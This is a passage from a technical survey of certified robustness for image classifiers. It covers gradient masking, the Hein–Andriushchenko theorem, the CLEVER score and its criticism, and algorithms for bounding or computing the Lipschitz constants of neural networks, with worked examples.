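and each sample of vᵀJ takes one backward pass. One sample per image was enough, because the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images. For a small MNIST network, training cost about 1.3 times as much as usual. The average Jacobian norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy was 98.9% without the penalty and 99.0% with it. Weight decay alone brought the norm down to 4.6.

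Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalised network withstood strong attacks better than an adversarially trained one, but the comparison favoured the penalty. The adversarial training used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, whereas one of the attacks, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

### Gradient masking

A network can have tiny gradients at the data and still have adversarial examples close by. Suppose the input has a single coordinate and the data point is at 0. Let g be the score of the class that wins there minus a rival's score. Within 0.01 of the data point, g equals 1. On either side, it then falls with a slope of 1,000 until it reaches −1 at a distance of 0.012, and stays there.

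The prediction changes at a distance of 0.011, but the gradient at the data point is zero. A Jacobian penalty at that point is also zero, so it does not penalise the steep change nearby. An attack that starts there and follows the gradient does not move, although testing the point 0.02 directly would reveal an adversarial example.

This is gradient masking, where the gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and calls for a metric to measure it. Without one, researchers who suspect masking have to design a stronger attack for each network, which is slow. Masking can also arise by accident. In adversarial training with single-step attacks, a network can learn a loss surface that a linear function approximates badly, so a single gradient step no longer finds the damaging perturbation.

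Defensive distillation, a well-known case, trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network and divides the scores by a "temperature" T during training but not afterwards. In use, the softmax therefore receives scores T times as large as in training, and the loss gradient almost vanishes, as in the example with k = 20. With T = 50, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that most gradient-sign examples made from distilled MNIST networks were identical to the original images, because the gradient had rounded to zero. Examples made for other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as often as they fooled undefended ones. Hoffman and colleagues trained a network with T = 100 that looked robust until they also used T = 100 in the attack, which restored the gradient.

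### The Hein–Andriushchenko theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a guarantee that masking cannot inflate, because it uses the largest gradient in a whole ball. Let y be the predicted class and j a rival, and define

L_j(R) = max ‖∇F_y(z) − ∇F_j(z)‖_q over all z within distance R of x,

where distances are in ℓp and q gives the dual norm. The theorem holds for any classifier with continuously differentiable scores. It says that the prediction cannot change under any perturbation of ℓp size up to

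α = max over R of min { min over j of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j(R), R }.

This is because the total change in the gap F_y − F_j between x and x + δ is the sum of its small changes along the straight line joining them, each of which depends on the gradient at that point. The gradient at x determines only the first of these changes. Since the attacker may choose any direction, the bound has to use the largest gradient anywhere in the ball. The gap then shrinks by at most L_j(R) · ‖δ‖, so it stays positive as long as this amount is less than the gap at x. The bound covers only points inside the ball, so α can't exceed R.

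A larger ball allows a larger certificate but may contain steeper gradients. In the table-top example (with its corners slightly rounded), the largest gradient is zero for every R up to 0.01, so the certificate is R. For a ball that includes the cliff, the ratio of the margin to the largest gradient is only 1/1,000. The best choice is therefore R = 0.01, which certifies a radius close to the true distance of 0.011. The gradient at the data point alone would have given an infinite radius.

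The theorem takes the gradient of the difference between the scores because only the difference decides the class. If both scores rise equally steeply in the same direction, their separate gradients are large but the difference does not change. For a linear classifier, the gradients are the same everywhere and α is exactly the distance to the boundary. If the ball grows to cover the whole input space, L_j(R) becomes the global Lipschitz constant of the difference. Brau and colleagues use this to link the theorem to the certificates of today's Lipschitz networks.

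### Bounding the gradient over a ball

Applying the theorem requires L_j(R) or an upper bound on it. Using an upper bound gives a smaller radius that is still valid. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds in ℓ2 for two kinds of classifier.

One is a network with a single hidden layer, where

F_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr · σ(u_r · x).

Here u_r holds the weights into hidden unit r, w_jr is its weight in the score of class j, and σ is the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope σ′ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The squared norm of the gap's gradient at a point z is

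Σ_r Σ_m β_rm · σ′(u_r · z) · σ′(u_m · z),

where β_rm = (w_jr − w_yr)(w_jm − w_ym)(u_r · u_m) depends only on the weights. Within the ball, u_r · z lies between u_r · x − R‖u_r‖₂ and u_r · x + R‖u_r‖₂. Because σ′ always increases, its largest and smallest possible values are at the ends of that range. The bound takes the largest values where β_rm is positive and the smallest where it is negative, adds everything up and takes the square root. It can be too high, because no single z has to produce all these extremes at once.

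With 1,024 hidden units, the sum has about a million terms. In deeper networks, the same method has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation rises rapidly.

The other kind is a kernel classifier, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity to example x_r is exp(−γ‖x − x_r‖₂²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The squared gradient of the gap is a sum over pairs of training examples. For each pair, Hein and Andriushchenko found the extreme values of the inner product of z − x_r and z − x_s, and of the two exponentials, as z ranges over the ball. They called the resulting bound not very tight, since it combines the worst case of every pair. The bound also took so much computation that they calculated guarantees only for the best settings.

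For the single-layer networks, they compared the local guarantee with one from a global bound, which multiplies ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ by the spectral norm of the first weight matrix. The global guarantee averaged 21% to 69% of the local one on MNIST and 13% to 24% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. They concluded that global bounds would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

To make the guarantees larger, they added a cross-Lipschitz penalty to the loss:

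Ω = (1 / nK²) · Σᵢ Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇F_l(xᵢ) − ∇F_m(xᵢ)‖₂²,

where n is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. Like the Jacobian penalty, Ω covers only the training points. The proof comes afterwards, from the bound over the ball, so a network that hid a cliff beside its training points would simply get a small certificate.

On MNIST the penalty strengthened the guarantees and increased the distance at which an attack succeeded, with similar or better accuracy. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 2.6 with the penalty, 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The image altered by 2.6 looked like something between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not significantly better. In a 32-layer residual network, the penalty doubled or tripled the distance that attacks needed, but accuracy was slightly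 lower and training took ten times as long. Hein and Andriushchenko had no guarantee for a network that deep, and left tight bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues estimated L_j(R) from samples so that they could score large ImageNet networks. They called the score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For an image x and a rival class j, the method works as follows.

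1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around x, compute the norm of the gap's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, and the fitted end point serves as the estimate of L_j(R).
4. Divide the gap at x by the estimate. If the result is larger than R, use R.

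The smallest result over all rival classes is the score for an attack with no particular target.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of a large batch of independent random numbers settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, which suits gradient norms because they cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant. The fitted upper limit lies above every sampled value, so the method tries to correct for sampling probably missing the true maximum. A statistical test found no significant departure from this distribution for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and target.

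Wood and Zhang's 1996 method estimates the Lipschitz constant from slopes between pairs of points. In high dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the slopes are far too small. For a CIFAR-10 convolutional network and random target classes, their method gave an average radius of 2.497 and CLEVER gave 0.146, while attacks succeeded at 0.372.

Weng and colleagues set R = 5 and compared the scores with the sizes of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network predict a chosen class. The table gives ℓ2 averages for eight of their eleven networks, with the runner-up class as the target.

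| Network | Attack succeeded at | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.190 | 0.144 |

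For most networks the score is somewhat below the attack distance, as an estimated lower bound should be, but in three rows it is higher, so it cannot be a true lower bound there. In the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, attacks succeeded at less than half the distance given by the score. The score exceeded the ℓ2 attack distance for at most 4% of individual images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess for Inception-v3 was fairly small.

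Some of these errors may arise because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a ball of radius 1.5 has less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 5. Almost every sampled gradient therefore comes from a point about 5 away from the image, while the attacks in the table succeeded at distances of up to about 1.5. If the gradient is larger close to the image, the samples will miss it.

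Weng and colleagues showed that in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, one for each region with a fixed activation pattern. The chance of sampling a value is proportional to the volume of its region within the ball, so sampling may miss the steepest region if it is small, even when the fitted distribution matches the sampled maxima well. The extreme value theorem also doesn't strictly apply here, because with enough samples per batch, every batch would have the same maximum.

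The method was practical but slow. Computing a batch of 1,024 gradients for ResNet-50 took 5 seconds on one graphics card, so 500 batches would take about 42 minutes for one image and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, built a counterexample. Take a network g that is easy to attack, and round its input before g receives it:

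f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

The function h is a staircase with 255 steps between 0 and 1. It only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so f is about as easy to fool as g. But h is flat everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient at randomly sampled points is almost surely zero. CLEVER then treats f as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz however narrow the ramps are. If the ramps take up a ten-billionth of each step, 512,000 random samples of a 784-pixel image have only about a 4% chance of landing on a ramp in any pixel.

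Goodfellow also argued that the problem can arise by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a saturated sigmoid unit can have a gradient so small that it is rounded to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished. He concluded that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not establish one.

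Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, so saturation in the softmax does not affect it. They also intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can handle a staircase function h with backward pass differentiable approximation. Since h(x) is close to x, the designer keeps h when computing the scores but treats it as the identity when computing gradients.

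They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two input transformations that mask gradients. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when they cut the colour depth from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so with the substitute gradient, masking no longer made the network look more robust than it was.

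This deals with the staircase only if the user knows it is there, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew the cause could remove it. If training has produced a plateau and a cliff in the network's weights, there is no separate step to replace. The reply also does not answer the basic objection that the largest sampled gradient can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger, and that dividing the margin by too small a number gives too large a radius. Fitting a distribution can raise the estimate, but is not guaranteed to raise it enough.

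The reply also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient norm b at the image itself and the largest curvature a in the ball, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives. Over a distance r, the gap can shrink by at most b·r + a·r²/2, so in ℓ2 the prediction is safe up to

r = (−b + √(b² + 2aM)) / a,

or up to R if that is smaller, where M is the gap to the chosen rival. With the exact value of a, this would be a proof. Weng and colleagues estimated a by sampling, so the second-order score has the same weakness. On a CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 0.026 for runner-up targets, compared with 0.024 for the original score, while attacks succeeded at 0.101.

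### How researchers describe sampled estimates in 2026

Recent surveys distinguish estimates from guarantees. Luo and colleagues list extreme value theory among the methods for estimating a Lipschitz constant and treat certified robustness separately. Brau and colleagues accept a certificate that holds only at a stated confidence level. A CLEVER score has no such level, because nothing limits the chance that the samples missed the steepest point.

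Numerical searches still help to check proofs. Luo and colleagues proved the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions, then used gradient-based optimisation to search for each function's steepest slope as a "sanity check". Finding a slope above 1/4 for the sigmoid would have shown that their constant was wrong.

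## Computing the constant of a trained network, from 2018

Sampling gradients cannot establish an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the product bound is often far too large to be useful. Starting in 2018, researchers developed algorithms that compute either the exact constant or a tighter upper bound from a trained network's weights.

### One matrix for each activation pattern

Because a ReLU network is linear as long as its activation pattern stays the same, the pattern of layer k acts like a diagonal matrix D_k, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, the Jacobian is

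J = W_K · D_{K−1} · … · W₂ · D₁ · W₁.

The exact ℓ2 constant is the largest spectral norm of J over the patterns that some input produces. Computing one such norm is easy, but n units have 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Many of these never occur, and an algorithm that includes them may overestimate the constant.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses a network that adds up its hidden units,

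f(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + ReLU(w_n · x).

The network's gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors w_k of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every pattern of on and off units occurs for some input, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of them. Some vectors partly cancel others, so whether to include one depends on which others are in the subset. Finding the best subset means maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

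Approximating the constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate. Froese and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. If the constant is zero, an estimate within any factor of it must also be zero, so an approximation algorithm would determine whether the network's output ever changes, which is already a hard problem.

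*Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny network with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

### Networks with few inputs

These proofs leave open whether the problem becomes easier when a network has few inputs or a simple structure. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so the output is a convex function of the input. The hardness proof of Scaman and Virmaux uses such a network.

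*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem geometrically. The sums λ₁w₁ + … + λ_nw_n, with each λ between 0 and 1, form a polytope called a zonotope. Each corner is the gradient of the network on one of its linear regions, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of any point in the zonotope.

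The difficulty of computing the constant depends on the distance measure. For ℓ1 distances, the dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate, so it is enough to sum the positive and negative entries of the weight vectors separately in each coordinate and take the total that is largest in magnitude. For ℓ∞ distances, the dual norm is the sum of absolute coordinates, and an algorithm can try all 2^d combinations of signs for the d coordinates. Checking each combination takes little computation, and a network with 10 inputs has only 1,024 of them, however many hidden units it has.

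For ℓ2, there are infinitely many directions to check. The best exact algorithms go through essentially all the corners of the zonotope. There can be about n^(d−1) corners, which is about 10²⁷ for 1,000 hidden units and 10 inputs. Das and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible for ℓ2 and for every other ℓp with a rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of n.

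This settled an open problem posed at a 2025 conference. Several groups answered it independently, and a pipeline of AI agents found a proof for the ℓ2 norm. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) also covers ℓ2, with a slightly weaker lower bound on the running time.

Approximation is easier here than for general networks. For any fixed error, such as 1%, there are algorithms whose running time depends on d only through a separate factor. That factor can still be enormous for an image with hundreds or thousands of inputs. The theorems also concern the hardest networks of each kind, so a particular trained network may be easier.

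### SeqLip

The product bound takes little compute, even for convolutional layers whose full matrices would not fit in memory. Scaman and Virmaux compute each spectral norm with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW until it points in the direction that W stretches most. They do each multiplication by differentiating half the squared length of the layer's output, with the bias removed, so any deep learning library can do it.

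Their second algorithm, SeqLip, tries to tighten the product bound when neighbouring layers stretch different directions most. The activation layer between them can rarely align the two directions, because it only scales each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1.

SeqLip splits each weight matrix into two rotations and a diagonal matrix of singular values. It divides the singular values between the activation layers on either side, then finds the slopes that maximise the norm at each activation layer separately. The product of these maxima is the bound. If a layer has at most about 20 units, the algorithm can check every on-off combination. For wider layers, a greedy version uses gradient ascent, which may miss the maximum, so its result is only an approximate upper bound. The greedy version's error was at most 1% wherever the researchers could compute the exact optimum.

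If the strongest directions of neighbouring layers are random and the other singular values are negligible, SeqLip reduces the bound by a factor of π at each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the total reduction would be a factor of about 100. The reduction was smaller in trained networks. The table gives results for networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, so a grid search comes very close to the true constant.

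| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product bound was over 1,100 times the grid-search value, and SeqLip was 144 times that value. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 million and greedy SeqLip gave 820,000, while the steepest slope found by a search was 108. For AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues had used, the two bounds were 36 million and 5.5 million, respectively. Scaman and Virmaux could not say how far these were above the true constant.

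### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, a method that bounds the Lipschitz constant without splitting the network at each activation layer. It replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies, then finds the best Lipschitz bound that follows from all the inequalities together.

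Compare the network at two inputs that differ by δ. For hidden unit i, let v_i be the resulting change in the unit's input and u_i the change in its output. If the slope of the activation function always lies between α and β, the ratio u_i/v_i does too, and therefore

(u_i − αv_i)(u_i − βv_i) ≤ 0.

For a ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, and the inequality becomes

u_i(v_i − u_i) ≥ 0.

This says that the output changes in the same direction as the input and by no more than the input does.

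Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The biases cancel in the differences, so v = W₁δ and the output changes by W₂u. To show that √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, it is enough to show that ‖W₂u‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖². LipSDP looks for nonnegative multipliers λ_i for which

‖W₂u‖² − ρ‖δ‖² + 2 · Σ_i λ_i u_i(v_i − u_i) ≤ 0

holds for all vectors δ and u. For changes that the network can really produce, every term in the sum is at least zero. The first two terms must then add up to zero or less, which is the bound.

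The left-hand side contains only squares and products of the entries of δ and u. It is therefore never positive exactly when the matrix

[ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers λ_i. Since ρ and T enter this matrix linearly, finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that solvers can bring to its global optimum. Setting every λ_i to ‖W₂‖₂² reproduces the product bound, so the optimum is never worse than that. Deeper networks need a larger matrix with one inequality for every hidden unit in every layer.

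Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. LipSDP-Network adds inequalities for pairs of units. It is wrong, though they presented it as the most accurate of the three. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed the error in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) with a network that approximates a cosine. The network's true constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network allowed arbitrarily small bounds.

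The pairwise inequality assumes that the difference between two units' output changes is limited in the same way as a single unit's output change. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the input of another rises from −1 to 0. The input changes are equal, so they differ by 0. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0, so the output changes differ by 1, which a slope of at most 1 would not allow.

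For MNIST networks with five hidden layers and over 97% accuracy, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip, an earlier method whose computation grows exponentially with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that the true constants were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound. For a ReLU network, that product is the Jacobian with every unit on, so the true constant can be smaller if no input turns every unit on. In the example with z = ReLU(−1000y), the norm of the product is a million, but the true constant is 0.

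Running time limits the method to small networks. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units, 28 seconds for 1,000 units and 735 seconds for 3,000 units. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for 3,000 units. A network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each took about 12 minutes, but only because the researchers split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

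LipSDP gave lower Lipschitz bounds for networks trained against projected gradient descent attacks than for normally trained ones. A Lipschitz bound computed after adversarial training provides a robustness guarantee that the training alone does not.

### Two networks worked by hand

The first example is a network on which LipSDP finds the exact constant:

f(x) = 0.1 · ReLU(2x₁) + 2 · ReLU(0.1x₂).

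The first layer has a spectral norm of 2 and the second has √(0.1² + 2²), about 2.0025, so the product bound is about 4.0. The gradient is (0.2, 0.2) where both units are on, and switching a unit off shortens it. The exact constant is therefore 0.2 · √2, about 0.283. The product bound is about 14 times the exact constant because the first layer stretches x₁ most, while the second layer gives that coordinate the smaller weight.

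LipSDP-Neuron reaches 0.283 with λ₁ = 0.02, λ₂ = 8 and ρ = 0.08. To check this, write a = 0.1u₁ and b = 2u₂. The output changes by a + b, and the left-hand side of the LipSDP inequality becomes

(a + b)² − 4a² − 4b² + 0.8aδ₁ + 0.8bδ₂ − 0.08(δ₁² + δ₂²).

Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the whole expression is at most

−2(a − 0.2δ₁)² − 2(b − 0.2δ₂)²,

which is never positive. The bound is √0.08, or about 0.283. The two multipliers have to be very different, so LipSDP-Layer, which uses the same multiplier for both units, only gets down to about 2.1.

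Suppose f is the gap between the scores of two classes and equals 1 at some input. The exact constant certifies a radius of 1/0.283, about 3.5, while the product bound certifies only 0.25.

On the second example, LipSDP does no better than the product bound:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x for every input, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. LipSDP also gives 2. The inequalities it uses for a ReLU hold for the identity function too. If both activations were the identity, the network would compute x − (−x) = 2x, so the inequalities cannot imply a bound below 2. In the real network, one unit is off whenever the other is on, but LipSDP-Neuron treats each unit separately and cannot use this.

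Ten such blocks in a row still compute x, but their product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. LipSDP gives the same bound because it must also cover identity activations, with which the blocks would compute 1,024x.

LipSDP also ignores the biases, which can change the constant a great deal. Kuang and colleagues consider a network with one input that alternately adds and subtracts units of the form ReLU(x + b_i). With 100 units and equal biases, the units cancel and the constant is 0. If the added units have a bias of −1 and the subtracted ones a bias of 1, the slope between x = −1 and x = 1 is −50. A method that uses only the weights gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least 50 even though the first network's constant is 0.

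Networks built to approximate simple functions can show the same growth with depth. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several bounds on ReLU networks that approximate x². One of the bounds was exact for one way of writing the network. It grew linearly with depth for another, while all the other bounds grew exponentially.

### Splitting LipSDP into smaller problems

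The matrix that LipSDP uses for a deep network is mostly zeros, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to replace the single large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This method is as accurate as LipSDP and faster, especially for deep networks.

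ECLipsE, a method from 2024, works through the network one layer at a time. As Kuang and colleagues explain, it measures changes in each layer with a weighted length that does not increase from one layer to the next. The square of this length is uᵀMu, where M is a matrix. The method starts with M₀ = I, the ordinary Euclidean length. For each ReLU layer k it chooses a diagonal matrix Λ_k of multipliers and computes

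M_k = Λ_k − ¼ · Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

At the last layer, ECLipsE finds the largest number F for which F · ‖W_K u‖² never exceeds the squared weighted length of u. The Lipschitz bound is 1/√F. ECLipsE fixes the multipliers of one layer before moving to the next, whereas LipSDP chooses them all together. Working layer by layer takes less computation but can give a looser bound.

In the first worked example, choosing Λ₁ with diagonal entries 0.5 and 200 gives M₁ diagonal entries 0.25 and 100. F is then 1/0.08, and the bound is again 0.283.

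A cheaper approach borrows the loop transformation from control theory. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For a ReLU,

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2,

and each half has a constant of ½. For one hidden layer, adding the constants of the two parts gives the bound

½ · ‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ½ · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂,

which never exceeds the product bound. The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it accounts for mismatched directions between the layers. In the first worked example the bound falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, and in the second it stays at 2. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses this additive rule. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the transformation as a bridge between the product bound and LipSDP.

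None of these methods is as fast as multiplying the norms of the layers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the LipSDP family as much less scalable than that approach.

### Local bounds and exact computation

Within a small ball around an input, many units cannot switch on or off. Fast-Lip, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, first calculates the range of each unit's input over the ball to identify units that are always on or always off. It then bounds the entries of the Jacobian, allowing only the remaining units to take either state.

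This helps with the second worked example. For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so the local constant is exactly 1. With ten blocks in a row, the range passes through each block unchanged, so the result is still 1, while the global bound is 1,024.

RecurJac (2019) bounds the Jacobian recursively through the layers and works with many kinds of activation function. Shi and colleagues (2022) generalised it by treating the chain rule for the Jacobian as another network and carrying linear upper and lower bounds through that network. For ℓ∞ distances, their bounds came close to the exact constant on tiny networks, and the method also worked on much larger networks that exact methods could not handle.

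Ranges can also tighten LipSDP. The slope limits α and β are both 1 for a unit that is always on and both 0 for a unit that is always off. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) calculates slope limits from such ranges, then uses a loop transformation to make the LipSDP condition convex for training. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extended ECLipsE to local constants. The original ECLipsE also required the lower slope limit to be zero, which excluded activations such as the leaky ReLU, whose slope is small but positive for negative inputs.

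If a unit switches on or off within the ball, an algorithm can divide the ball into pieces. In the second worked example, both units switch between −0.3 and 0.7, and a method that treats the units separately returns a bound of 2. Cutting the interval at zero leaves two pieces, each with one unit on and the other off, so the constant is 1 on both pieces and therefore on the whole interval.

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network in any ℓp norm. The algorithm keeps a list of regions with an upper bound for each, and repeatedly splits regions to tighten the bounds. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. *ExLipBaB* (2026) applies the same approach to piecewise linear networks in general, and always splits the region with the largest upper bound.

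LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, gives each undecided ReLU a 0-or-1 variable, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. LiPopt, from 2020, treats the size of the gradient as a polynomial to maximise and computes a series of increasingly tight upper bounds. It needs less computation when each unit connects to only a few others.

The number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so exact methods work only on small networks. Bhowmick and colleagues themselves say that computing the exact constant of a large network is "almost infeasible". Exact methods are still useful for measuring how loose the faster bounds are.

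### Bounds on curvature

A local Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest point in the whole ball, although the gradient near the input may be much smaller. A bound on curvature limits how fast the gradient can grow. The second-order version of CLEVER calculates a radius from the gap M between two classes, the length b of the gap's gradient at the input, and a sampled estimate of the largest curvature a. With a proven upper bound in place of the estimate, the same formula gives a certificate. For M = 1, b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the radius is 1.81. The Hein–Andriushchenko theorem gives 1.32 if the gradient is known only to be at most 0.1 + 0.5R within distance R, because the theorem assumes the largest possible gradient along the whole path, while the curvature formula lets the gradient grow gradually.

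For one hidden layer with a smooth activation σ, the matrix of second derivatives of the gap is

Σ_k c_k · σ″(w_k · x + b_k) · w_k w_kᵀ,

where w_k and b_k are the weights and bias of unit k and c_k is its weight in the gap. Its spectral norm is at most the largest |σ″| times the largest |c_k| times ‖W₁‖₂². For the softplus, σ″ never exceeds ¼. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* develops bounds on second derivatives for networks more generally.

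The method does not work for ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero and no finite a can cover the jump.

### Making the product bound tight through training

The methods above leave the trained weights unchanged. Kuang and colleagues instead trained the network to keep the product bound small, and found that the bound can then become nearly exact.

Many different sets of weights give the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output unchanged but can greatly increase the product bound. The first worked example has this problem. If both units had an input weight of 0.2 and an output weight of 1, the function would be the same and the product bound would equal the exact constant, 0.283. Ordinary training does not push the weights toward this scaling, but adding a penalty on the product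 bound does.

Kuang and colleagues proved a version of this for deep linear networks whose layers together compute the identity. The product bound reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each weight matrix stretches all directions equally. For nonlinear networks they had to rely on experiments.

They also changed the activation to remove two other sources of looseness: units that are off and biases that cancel. Each hidden value z goes through both cos z and sin z. The squares of the two slopes add to 1 at every z, so the pair never goes flat as a ReLU does. A bias inside a cosine or sine is unnecessary, because trigonometric identities can move it into the weights of the next layer.

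Training adds μ times the product bound to the usual loss. On MNIST, the network reached 98% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant between 5.5 and 6. The upper bound is the product of the layer norms, and the lower bound comes from a search for the two inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input distance. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier upper bounds of 50 to 500 for networks of similar accuracy.

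Rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the robustness, so a second experiment fixed the bound at ten values from 10 to 100 and compared the training loss. At a fixed bound, the loss tends to be lower when the margins are larger. The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten values. At the three smallest, a network whose layers have a constant of at most 1 by design had a lower loss. A ReLU network with the same penalty as the cosine–sine network had six times its loss at a bound of 10 and almost twice its loss at 100. Test accuracy was similar for all methods, between 98.05% and 98.79%.

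These networks had only 100 units per hidden layer, and MNIST is an easy dataset, so the experiments do not show how much the penalty would reduce accuracy on harder images.

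## Building networks whose constant is known, 2017 to 2021

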